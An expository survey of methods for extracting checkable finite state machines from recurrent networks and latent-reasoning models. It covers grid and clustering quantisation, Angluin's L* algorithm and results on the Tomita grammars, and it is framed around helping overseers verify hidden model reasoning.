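# Extracting checkable state machines from recurrent networks and latent reasoning models

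## What an extracted state machine is and why overseers might want one

State machine extraction means building, from a trained neural network, a small explicit machine that behaves as the network does. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006), a thesis that surveys the field's first fifteen years, describes the usual product as a finite state machine that mimics the network but is easier to understand. The networks are mostly recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector of numbers forward from each item to the next. Such a network stores what it has learned in its weights, and nobody can read rules off those. A state machine consists almost entirely of rules, so a person can read a small one and a program can check a much larger one. Overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system is safe to use, have a fairly new reason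 to want this, because some language models now carry out intermediate steps of reasoning in hidden vectors instead of writing them out as text.

### States, symbols and transitions

A simple state machine can read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is even. Each 0 or 1 is a symbol. The machine has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even because zero is an even number. A 1 moves it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. Each of these moves is a transition. Drawn on paper, the machine is two circles, with an arrow labelled 1 running each way between them and an arrow labelled 0 looping from each circle back to itself. If Even is the accepting state, the machine accepts any string that leaves it in Even, such as 1001. It rejects 1011, which takes it from Even to Odd, keeps it in Odd, then sends it to Even and back to Odd. The four transitions determine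 whether the machine accepts or rejects a string of any length.

This is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) defines one as ⟨Σ, Q, q₀, F, δ⟩: a finite alphabet Σ of symbols, a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a function δ that takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state. The automaton is deterministic because δ always returns exactly one state. In the example, δ(Even, 1) = Odd and δ(Even, 0) = Even. Much of the research uses machines hardly bigger than this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages over 0 and 1 whose automata have between three and six states. One of them accepts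 strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states, one for each combination of the two parities.

A transition system is more general than a DFA. Katoen's university course *Model Checking* (2019) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation specifying which states can follow each state under each action, one or more initial states, and labels for the basic facts that hold in each state. It has no accepting states, it may have infinitely many states, and one action may lead to several possible successors. Engineers use transition systems to model things that keep running and reacting, such as a traffic light, where the state is the current colour. A state is reachable if some run from an initial state arrives at it. A DFA can be treated as a transition system with finitely many states, whose actions are input symbols and whose states are labelled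 "accept" or "reject".

### A recurrent network is already a state machine

A recurrent network computes

h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t is a vector standing for the t-th symbol, h_t is the hidden state after that symbol, and g is a function that training has fixed. A second function f turns a hidden state into an output, in the simplest case "accept" or "reject". Set beside the automaton, g plays the part of δ, the starting vector h₀ plays the part of q₀, and f does the work of F. Weiss and colleagues accordingly remark that such a network can be read as a deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine.

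A recurrent network is already a state machine, but it has too many states to check one by one. The number is finite in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision, but even a modest hidden state of 100 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^1600 possible settings, roughly 10^481. A network that has learned to track the parity of 1s needs only one bit of memory, but it may produce a slightly different vector after every string it reads.

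Extraction relies on the assumption that these vectors fall into a few groups and that differences within a group never affect the network's output. Two hidden states h and h′ can share one state of the machine if, for every possible continuation of the input, the network gives the same output whether it starts from h or from h′. If finitely many such groups cover every hidden state the network can reach, a DFA exists that reproduces the network exactly. But there may be infinitely many groups. For example, a network that counted brackets, accepting only strings with as many opening as closing ones, would need a new group for every number it could count to. Nobody can establish that two hidden states can share a state by trying continuations one at a time, because there are infinitely many continuations.

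Most current language models are transformers, which have no hidden state of fixed size. A transformer passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention uses vectors stored for all the earlier tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats this store, the key-value cache, as the transformer's counterpart to a recurrent state. The cache has one row per token in each layer, so it grows with every token. If the whole cache counts as the state, the model never returns to an earlier state, and a state machine extracted from it would be just a long list of states. Some variants, such as models with linear attention, compress the past into a matrix of fixed size, which makes them more like recurrent networks.

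### Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors

A language model that writes a chain of thought writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as working memory, and an overseer can read it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, point out that the written steps do not always match the computation that produced the answer. The steps have still helped users judge how far to trust a model, and the paper cites calls from other researchers to preserve them for that reason.

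Latent reasoning moves the intermediate steps out of the text. It comes in two forms. In one, the model feeds its own vectors back to itself as inputs. Ordinarily, a language model turns its last hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary, picks a word, and takes that word's vector as the next input. Coconut, the method introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), skips the word and uses the last hidden state directly as the next input. It does this for as many steps as the designer allows, then returns to words. Training starts from written solutions and replaces the written steps with these latent tokens, one stage at a time. Related methods feed back a weighted blend of several word vectors instead. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches and presents a model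 that enters and leaves latent mode in the middle of its written reasoning, so a reader sees text with gaps in it.

In the other form, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, the model runs the same block of layers several times over before it produces a word. Zhu and colleagues trace the design to an architecture called the Universal Transformer. Some versions loop a fixed number of times, and others stop when a built-in test says that the vector has settled or that enough computation has gone in. (The literature also speaks of "vertical" and "horizontal" latent reasoning. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) the vertical axis is the amount of computation at one position in the text, and the horizontal axis is whether the latent state carries forward from one position to the next. This is a different division: the survey by Zhu and colleagues puts some methods that feed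 hidden states back under "vertical", alongside looped layers.)

Latent reasoning is attractive partly because a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. By the survey's estimate, a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960, about 2,700 times as much. This is the most that could pass from one step to the next, and a model may use very little of it. Either way, the change is unwelcome for an overseer, who gets a few thousand numbers instead of a sentence. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the individual coordinates of such vectors have no straightforward correspondence to features that people can interpret.

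But the change also makes the model more like a recurrent network. In both forms, the model repeatedly passes a fixed-size vector through the same function, much as a recurrent network does with its hidden state, whereas an ordinary transformer does not. People have extracted state machines from recurrent networks, so they may be able to extract them here too. The analogy is loose, because attention to the prompt and to earlier steps also influences the next step.

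### A machine small enough to check exhaustively

Extraction aims to find a state machine with few enough states that a program can visit every reachable one, so that the program can examine the machine in place of the network. *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bollig, Leucker and Neider, 2022) describes such stand-ins as surrogate models, chosen from a class for which good analysis and verification techniques already exist.

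Suppose somebody has extracted a state machine from an assistant that can make payments, and its states include Waiting, Approved and Paid. The overseer wants to know that the assistant never pays without approval. A program can check this on the machine by starting at the initial state and following every transition except those leading into Approved, marking each state it visits. If it reaches Paid, it prints the path, a sequence of inputs that leads to an unapproved payment. If it runs out of new states without reaching Paid, the machine has no such sequence of any length. Testing can't establish this, because there is always a longer sequence left to try. This search is the basic form of model checking.

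Exhaustive checking works only while the number of states stays manageable. In Katoen's example, a program with ten locations, three true-or-false variables and five variables ranging over ten values has up to 10 · 2³ · 10⁵ = 8,000,000 states. Adding one array of 50 bits multiplies that figure by 2⁵⁰, to about 9 × 10²¹. Software can easily search the first machine but cannot feasibly list the states of the second one by one. A network's own state space is far larger than either, so a smaller machine has to be extracted from it before this kind of checking is possible.

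### Understanding, predicting and proving

An extracted machine that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. Jacobsson listed four possible goals for extraction (modelling the task, explaining the network, verifying it and finding its errors) and argued that the right measure of quality depends on the goal. For oversight, it helps to distinguish between understanding a network, predicting its behaviour and proving something about it.

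A machine meant to help a reader understand a network has to be short, and its states have to mean something to that reader. It can leave out some of the network's behavior. For example, the two-circle diagram is a good explanation of a network that tracks parity, even if the network starts making mistakes on strings longer than 200 symbols.

To predict what a network will do, an extracted machine has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. The relevant measure is therefore fidelity, the share of inputs on which the machine and the network give the same output. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share on which the machine gives the right output. Wang and colleagues found that in some cases the extracted automata classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. That is useful for recovering the grammar behind the data but not for predicting the network, because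 the machine can be more accurate only on strings where the two disagree.

Proving something about a network takes more than a high-fidelity machine. A statement such as "the network never accepts a string of this kind" covers every string, so one exception refutes it. There are 1,048,576 strings of 0s and 1s of length 20. A machine that agrees with the network on all but one of them has a fidelity above 99.9999 per cent. A random sample of a thousand strings has about one chance in a thousand of including the exception, which may be the forbidden case. A safety proof about the machine carries over to the network only if the machine is a sound abstraction, meaning that it includes every behaviour the network has, possibly along with some it lacks. Few extraction methods guarantee this. Weiss and colleagues say that when their procedure finishes, the automaton and the network may still differ.

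Finding faults is much less demanding. The same team trained networks that scored 100 per cent on both their training and test data. While extracting automata from them, the team found strings that some of the networks got wrong. Anyone can confirm such an error by running the network on the string, after which the quality of the automaton no longer matters. An unsound machine can therefore help show that a network is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

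### A short history

The link between neural networks and state machines dates to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts described nervous systems as networks of on-off units that amount to finite automata. Jacobsson dates the modern work to around 1990, when Cleeremans and colleagues, and then Elman, grouped the hidden states of small trained networks and found clusters that resembled the states of an automaton or the classes of words. Giles and colleagues soon added the transitions between the groups, which produced a machine that could be run. In 1993 Kolen called this work "fool's gold" because different ways of dividing the same continuous space can yield different kinds of machines. A second approach arrived in 2017 and 2018, when Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, and separately Mayr and Yovine, applied Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton from answers to queries. *Formal Abstractions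 of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) surveys the field and also covers automata with numerical weights and context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, while Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, judged that exact learning scaled poorly to natural language. By then transformers had displaced recurrent networks in most language work. Coconut brought back a form of recurrence at the end of 2024, which started a debate about what the hidden steps do. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns earlier studies had credited to latent recurrence also appear in comparison models without recurrence, and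 even in untrained ones.

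## Extraction by dividing up the hidden state space

The oldest extraction methods quantise the continuous space of hidden states, which means dividing it into a finite set of regions, and treat each region as one state of the machine. Jacobsson found the same four ingredients in nearly all of them: quantising the space, running the network on inputs to generate states and outputs, building transition rules from those observations, and usually minimising the result. The methods differ mainly in how they draw the regions and choose the inputs, and either choice can change the extracted machine.

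### The procedure

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) described in detail the earliest and most widely used version, which works roughly as follows.

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol. Plots of these vectors show whether they form clusters.
2. Divide the space into regions. Omlin and Giles cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which gives a grid of boxes.
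3. Start from the network's initial vector. Feed in each symbol of the alphabet and note the region where the new vector lands. A region reached for the first time becomes a new state, and the vector that reached it represents the whole region from then on. If the region is already a state, add only the arrow. Carry on level by level (a breadth-first search) until every state has an arrow for every symbol.
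4. Mark each state as accepting or rejecting according to the network's output for the vector that represents it.
5. Minimise. Put the accepting states in one group and the rejecting states in another. If two states in a group move to different groups on the same symbol, split the group, and repeat until nothing splits. Each remaining group becomes one state.

Minimising the machine never changes which strings it accepts. It can merge redundant states created by too fine a partition, but it can't split a region that groups vectors the network treats differently.

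### A parity network with one hidden unit

Take a network with a single hidden unit h, which starts at 0.4 and changes as follows:

h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1)) after a 0

h_t = tanh(−2h_(t−1)) after a 1

The network accepts if h is above zero. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign, so a 0 preserves the sign of h and a 1 flips it. The sign therefore tracks the parity of the 1s for inputs of any length. The size of h depends only on how many symbols the network has read. It goes through 0.40, 0.66, 0.87 and 0.94, and approaches 0.957. The network keeps producing new values, although the task needs only two states.

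Cutting the range at zero puts the start in the upper region. From the start, a 0 leads to 0.66, in the same region, and a 1 leads to −0.66, in the lower one. From −0.66, a 0 leads to −0.87 and a 1 to 0.87. The search ends with two states and four arrows, which form the Even and Odd machine. The network never produces a value between −0.66 and 0.40, so a cut anywhere in that gap gives the same machine.

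With eight intervals of width 0.25, the search visits five: the one containing 0.40, the ones containing 0.66 and −0.66, and the two at the ends. Three of the five resulting states accept and two reject. A 0 always leads to a state of the same kind, accepting or rejecting, and a 1 always leads to a state of the other kind. Minimisation therefore splits neither group and returns the same two-state machine.

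A single cut at 0.5 produces the wrong machine. It puts the starting value of 0.40 in the lower region with every odd value. The search marks that region as accepting, because the network accepts at 0.40. A 1 leads from 0.40 to −0.66, which is in the same region, so the search records a loop. A 0 leads to the upper region, which also accepts, and from there a 1 leads back down. Both states accept, so minimisation merges them into a single state that accepts every string. The resulting machine agrees with the network on half of the strings of any given length, and its diagram doesn't show the error.

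### Equal intervals and clusters

A grid with q intervals in each of d dimensions has q^d cells. For 50 hidden units and q = 2 that is 2^50, about 10^15, and for q = 3 it is about 7 × 10^23. Omlin and Giles point out that the search visits only the cells that the network actually reaches, and that these are often few. But q = 2 is already the coarsest grid available, and it slices through the middle of every axis wherever the hidden states happen to lie. A single cluster that straddles the midpoint on ten of the 50 axes can scatter over 1,024 cells. Raising q to fix one ambiguous cell also refines the grid everywhere else. (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav later avoided this by splitting regions only where a counterexample showed a need.)

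Clustering instead defines the regions from the recorded vectors. The most common method, k-means, starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. The user chooses K, the number of regions, so it no longer depends on the number of hidden units. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth introduced k-means to this problem in 1993 and, according to Jacobsson, ran the breadth-first search from the cluster centres. Because a centre is an average, the network may never produce that vector. Cechin and colleagues used both k-means and fuzzy clustering in 2003. Fuzzy clustering gives each vector a degree of membership in several clusters, which suits vectors that lie between two of them.

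All of these methods group vectors that are close together, but a state of the machine should group vectors that lead to the same outputs for any later input. Close vectors may lead to different outputs ten symbols later, and distant ones may be interchangeable. Jacobsson argued for regions that are functionally coherent rather than spatially compact.

Clusters can also drift, as Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, where the learned states became unstable as test strings got longer. They therefore changed the network so that, as Omlin and Giles describe it, a step function replaced the smooth activation whenever the network classified a string. Only a finite set of hidden vectors could then occur. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, assuming that each hidden state is a discrete state blurred by errors in the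 weights. These designs make extraction easy, but they don't help someone who has to examine an existing network.

Jacobsson's survey lists eight quantisation techniques but no study that compares them. The only experimental comparison of extraction methods it covers favoured a method by Vahed and Omlin that uses the network's inputs and outputs but not its hidden states.

### Searching or sampling

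Jacobsson's taxonomy sorts the methods by the type of machine they extract, how they quantise the state space, how they generate states, and the networks and tasks they are applied to. The methods generate states either by a search like the one above or by sampling, which means running the network on realistic strings and counting the transitions between regions.

A search always yields a deterministic machine with an arrow from each state for every symbol, because it tests each region exactly once per symbol. This doesn't show that the network behaves as regularly, since other vectors in the same region might lead elsewhere and the search doesn't test them. The search also explores inputs that may never occur in use, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the alphabet.

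Sampling reveals conflicting transitions, where the same region and symbol lead sometimes to one region and sometimes to another. Schellhammer and colleagues kept only the most frequent transition in each conflict and sent missing transitions to a "rescue state". Tiňo and colleagues kept the frequencies as probabilities, which gives a stochastic machine.

A majority vote can produce a badly wrong machine, as it does for the parity network with its cut at 0.5. On long strings the lower region holds mostly odd values, so the vote marks it as rejecting and gives it a loop on 0 and a transition to the upper region on 1. The resulting machine has two states and the correct transitions, but it starts in the wrong state. It therefore accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s and disagrees with the network on every string. The discarded transitions were the only sign of the error, so anyone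 who extracts a machine by majority vote should report how many they discarded.

### Choosing among several machines

Different values of q often give different machines, several of which may classify all the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles suggested starting at q = 2, increasing it, and keeping the first machine that fits the training set. To test the rule, they generated a random ten-state automaton and trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden units, on each of five training sets. They then extracted machines with q from 2 to 10. The table gives average error rates against the original automaton on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

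| Training strings | Networks | Smallest machine that fits | Other machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Except with the smallest training set, the rule picks the better grammar, but this may be the wrong machine for an overseer who wants to predict the network. With 1,000 training strings, the networks erred on 4.59 per cent of the long strings and the chosen machines on 0.02 per cent, so on average a network and its machine must have disagreed on at least 4.5 per cent. The rejected machines had error rates close to those of the networks and may have made the same mistakes, though similar error rates don't establish that. Such an overseer should choose q by agreement with the network on fresh strings. Jacobsson found no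 study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy.

### The Tomita grammars

The seven Tomita grammars, which date from 1982, are a convenient test because the correct automaton for each is known. Wang and colleagues trained networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, clustered the hidden states with k-means, and kept the most frequent transitions. They also varied the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and tested the extracted automata on strings of 200 symbols. The last column of the table gives the shortest reported training run that yielded an automaton with a perfect score.

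| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 90 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 300 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 10 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 40 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 800 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 210 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 60 |

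Networks were hardest to train on grammars 5 and 6, where the loss fell slowly and varied widely between networks. In grammar 5, changing any one symbol of an accepted string produces a string that the network must reject, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such small differences take longer to learn. Networks trained on this grammar made little progress until around epoch 800, and extraction produced a correct automaton only after that.

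Extraction was hardest for grammar 3. For each grammar, the team trained ten networks from different random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each with every K from 3 to 15, making 130 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the automaton classified every short test string correctly. The success rate was 100 per cent for grammar 1, 50 per cent for grammar 3 and 75 per cent on average. Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to small values of K. The correct automaton for grammar 3 has five states, but the extracted ones had six because they also encoded the minimum string length in the training data. At most three of the 13 values of K were too small for six states, so at least about half of the failures happened with enough clusters. In practice K had to be well above the number of states, around eight or more, and minimisation removed the surplus states. In larger networks,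 with more than 20 hidden units, most values of K worked for grammar 3.

The results for grammar 4 show that an automaton can match the grammar but poorly describe the network it was extracted from. After 40 epochs the network classified all the short test strings correctly but under 1 per cent of the 200-symbol strings. The extracted automaton classified all the long strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of them. (These figures are labelled as errors in the paper's table, but 1.0 is a perfect score in its text.) Nearly every random string of that length contains 000 and should be rejected, so the network must have accepted almost all of those strings.

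### Watching states merge during training

Extraction can also help explain how a network comes to contain a state machine. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on the parity of every string of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each epoch. They treated the hidden vector after each string as a state, and counted vectors within a small distance of each other as the same state, instead of using a grid or k-means.

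Early in training, the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, in effect memorising the training data. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until transitions led back to existing states and the automaton became finite. At that point the network's error dropped on all string lengths at once, and the trained network handled strings of up to 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states gave the same outputs for every possible future input, which is the condition for mapping two hidden states to one automaton state.

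The explanation rests on continuity. If two strings call for the same outputs from here on and the network already gets one of them right, moving the other string's vector closer also improves its prediction. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull such vectors together. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, they merge only if their target outputs agree after every continuation and

C < N · G^(n−m)

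Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, G is the scale of the initial weights (below 1), m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. So merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights, and longer strings merge more easily.

The experiments confirmed this. Networks with too little data or large initial weights kept the tree and scored at chance on strings of 100 symbols, though they fitted the training set perfectly. A search in such a network keeps finding new states, which is a useful sign that the network has memorised its examples. Where merging occurred, the vectors for short strings often stayed apart, so the extracted automaton had many more than two states until minimisation reduced it to two. One should therefore expect surplus states in a machine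 extracted from a network that has learned the task properly.

### Whose states are they?

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted machine may come from the observer's partition rather than from the network. In one example, he started a chaotic network with three hidden units from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. No matter how small the cells are, some cell will eventually contain vectors with different futures, so the extracted machine looks nondeterministic although the network is deterministic.

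His other example has no network in it. A point travels round a circle at a steady speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each trip round the circle produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Together, the sequences from points moving at many speeds form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognise because doing so requires unlimited counting. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. This is less of a problem for someone studying a single trained network, since a point at one fixed speed produces at most three different sequences with two regions. But the example shows that the type of machine needed to describe a system can depend on how the observer divides up its states.

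Kolen conceded that none of this matters to an engineer who wants the automaton and will throw the network away. It does matter to an overseer, because people will keep using the network.

Wang and colleagues took their experiments as an answer to Kolen, because extraction succeeded whatever initial hidden state they gave the network before training. That result is reassuring about training on regular languages, but it doesn't answer Kolen's objection. Kolen worried that nearby vectors in one fixed network drift apart, and Wang and colleagues didn't choose any of their networks for being chaotic.

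Casey (1996) gave a better reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proving that a network that performs a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that it stays correct under small disturbances, must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. Each state of the automaton corresponds to a separate region with some room inside it, and each symbol carries every point of one region into the region for the next state. For example, suppose that noise shifts the parity network's h by up to 0.26 after every step. A value at least 0.40 away from zero moves to at least 0.66 away, and the noise can then bring it no closer than 0.40. The sign therefore stays correct forever, and the two regions exist regardless of how an observer divides the state space.

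This doesn't require one tight cluster per state. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland reported in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989) that a network can recognise a grammar perfectly even if its hidden patterns don't match the grammar's nodes one for one. A single region may contain several clusters, as in the streaming parity networks.

Casey also concluded that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. He later acknowledged that his proof of this corollary was technically incorrect and addressed the error in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen similarly proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that any amount of noise, however small, reduces the power of a broad class of analog models to that of finite automata. But a finite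 automaton may still have far too many states to check, and a network can keep more states distinct when there is less noise.

Casey's theorem guarantees that the right regions exist if the network computes robustly, but it doesn't show whether a given network does so or where the regions lie. Jacobsson describes a test, proposed by Blair and Pollack in 1997, that repeatedly refines the grid and treats endless growth in the number of regions as a sign that the network isn't a finite-state machine. Counting states after minimisation is better. In the parity network, finer grids keep separating nearby values of h, but the minimised machine has two states at every q from 2 upwards. No finite number of refinements can distinguish endless growth from growth that would stop at some very large machine. Kolen thought that distinguishing a small nondeterministic system from a large deterministic one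 was probably intractable.

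## Extraction by asking the network questions

When a partition determines the machine, one badly placed region can cause a wrong transition. A second family of methods builds the machine from the network's outputs on chosen strings. These methods use hidden states, if at all, only to find strings that the machine gets wrong. Most of them use L*, the algorithm from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987).

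### L* on a small language

L* learns a DFA from a teacher, which is anything that can answer two kinds of question about a language. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA and asks whether it accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies. Membership queries alone can't identify the language, because infinitely many languages fit any finite list of answers.

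L* stores the answers in an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix gives different answers after them. The table can include only finitely many of the possible suffixes, so L* treats prefixes with identical rows as leading to the same state until an answer shows otherwise.

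Take the fourth Tomita grammar, the strings of 0s and 1s with no three 0s in a row.

1. The table starts with one row and one column, both for the empty string. The empty string is in the language, so the only cell holds a yes.
2. L* looks one symbol ahead. The strings 0 and 1 are also in the language, so their rows match the row that already exists. A table is closed when every one-symbol extension of a row matches some row in this way.
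3. A closed table yields a hypothesis, with one state for each distinct row. The empty prefix gives the starting state, the column for the empty suffix shows which states accept, and each symbol leads from a prefix's row to the row of the extended prefix. Here the hypothesis is a single accepting state with a loop on 0 and a loop on 1, which accepts every string.
4. The teacher rejects this machine and returns a counterexample, say 000.
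5. L* adds the endings of the counterexample (0, 00 and 000) as columns and fills the new cells with membership queries. The prefix 0 now has a row unlike any other, so the table is no longer closed and 0 becomes a row of its own. The same then happens to its extension 00, and to 000.

| Prefix | followed by nothing | by 0 | by 00 | by 000 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | yes | no | no 0 at the end |
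| 0 | yes | yes | no | no | one 0 at the end |
| 00 | yes | no | no | no | two 0s at the end |
| 000 | no | no | no | no | 000 has occurred |

Of the remaining extensions, 1, 01 and 001 match the first row, and 0000 and 0001 match the last, so the table is closed again. The second hypothesis has four states. A 0 moves the machine to the next state in the table and a 1 returns it to the first, except in the last state, which the machine never leaves. This is the correct machine, and L* needed one counterexample and 24 different membership queries to find it.

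Angluin's original version adds the counterexample's prefixes as rows instead of its suffixes as columns. Two rows may then look the same although they belong to different states, so the algorithm also has to check that the table is consistent. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud call a table consistent if prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after the same symbol is added to each. If the table is not consistent, L* adds a column that separates the prefixes that violate this condition.

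Each counterexample forces at least one new state, and no hypothesis has more states than the smallest correct DFA, so the number of equivalence queries can't exceed the number of states in that DFA. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. Both bounds assume that some DFA recognises the language and that the teacher never makes a mistake.

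### A network in the role of teacher

Running the network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because the network has far too many hidden states to compare with the proposed machine one by one, and the general problem is undecidable. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the L* machine with a second machine, called an abstraction, which they build by partitioning the hidden state space, much as Omlin and Giles did. If the two machines differ on a string, at least one of them does not match the network, and running the network on that string shows which.

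At first the whole space is a single region. The procedure feeds symbols to the network and tracks both the region containing the hidden vector and the current state of the L* machine. It looks for two kinds of conflict.

In a classification conflict, the network accepts a string that the L* machine rejects, or the reverse. The string is a counterexample and goes straight back to L*.

In a partitioning conflict, two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states of the L* machine. L* produces only minimal machines, so there is a suffix s such that its machine accepts one of w₁s and w₂s and rejects the other. The abstraction puts w₁ and w₂ in one state, so it must classify w₁s and w₂s the same way. The procedure runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the network classifies either one differently from the L* machine, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains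 vectors from which the network classifies the same suffix differently, and the procedure splits the region.

The one-unit parity network, which starts at h = 0.40 and accepts when h is above zero, shows how a region is split. L* gets the correct Even and Odd machine from membership queries alone, since the empty string and the string 1 already have different rows. The search then begins with one region. A 0 takes h to 0.66 and leaves the L* machine in Even, so there is no conflict. A 1 takes h from 0.40 to −0.66, still in the only region, but moves the L* machine to Odd. The empty suffix separates Even from Odd. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, as the L* machine does, so the partition is wrong. The first cut is made halfway between the new vector and the average of the earlier ones, at about −0.07. The search starts again, finds no further conflict, and accepts the machine.

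Later splits use a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side of it. Each split divides only the region where the conflict arose, so it adds just one region regardless of how many hidden units the network has.

This method answers part of Kolen's objection. L* builds the machine from the network's outputs, and it separates two states only when the network has classified actual strings differently. A bad partition therefore can't add states of its own, but it can let the search stop too soon.

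The search can easily accept a wrong machine while the partition is still coarse. Suppose L* proposes the one-state machine from the example above, which accepts every string, when the partition has only one region. The search tries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, and 0 and 1 land in the region the empty string has already reached. The search therefore finds no conflict and accepts the machine, which is wrong about 000. Weiss and colleagues use two safeguards against this. They test every proposed machine on one string the network accepts and one it rejects, or on a batch of random strings, and they make the first refinement cut the space along ten dimensions at once. In the extended version of 2022, they switched these safeguards off for 180 networks. Most of the resulting machines had about two states and agreed with their networks on only 55 to 75 per cent of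 strings.

Even with the safeguards, convergence doesn't prove that the machine and the network are equivalent, because the search, like Omlin and Giles's, follows only one hidden vector per region. In 54 extractions from networks trained on random languages, the 2018 procedure converged on exactly the right language 36 times. It once accepted a poorly matching two-state machine for a network trained on a five-state language.

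### Results on regular languages

For networks trained on the Tomita grammars, the 2018 version extracted and accepted the correct machine in under two seconds each. The Tomita grammars are small tests, so the team then tried random languages with a three-letter alphabet and a smallest DFA of ten states. They trained nine GRUs (a common type of recurrent network whose gates control what it remembers) with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. The extracted machines agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Most of the machines had ten or eleven states, though one had 155.

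The team ran interval partitioning on the same networks with two intervals per dimension, but it didn't finish within the limit of 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states and lacked transitions needed to process nearly all strings of 1,000 symbols. They were very accurate on the strings they covered, but this may only mean that almost every hidden vector was in its own cell.

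The 2022 experiments add k-means and LSTMs, another type of gated network. The table gives averages for networks with 100 hidden units per layer and ten-state languages over three letters. Agreement is measured against the network on strings of 1,000 symbols.

| Network | Method | Seconds | States | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | L* with refinement | 21 | 23 | 99% |
| LSTM | k-means | 63 | 12 | 74% |
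| LSTM | two intervals per dimension | 501 | 83,402 | 100%, on the 2% of strings covered |
| GRU | L* with refinement | 14 | 23 | 100% |
| GRU | k-means | 27 | 11 | 94% |
| GRU | two intervals per dimension | 500 | 103,488 | 100%, on the 6% of strings covered |

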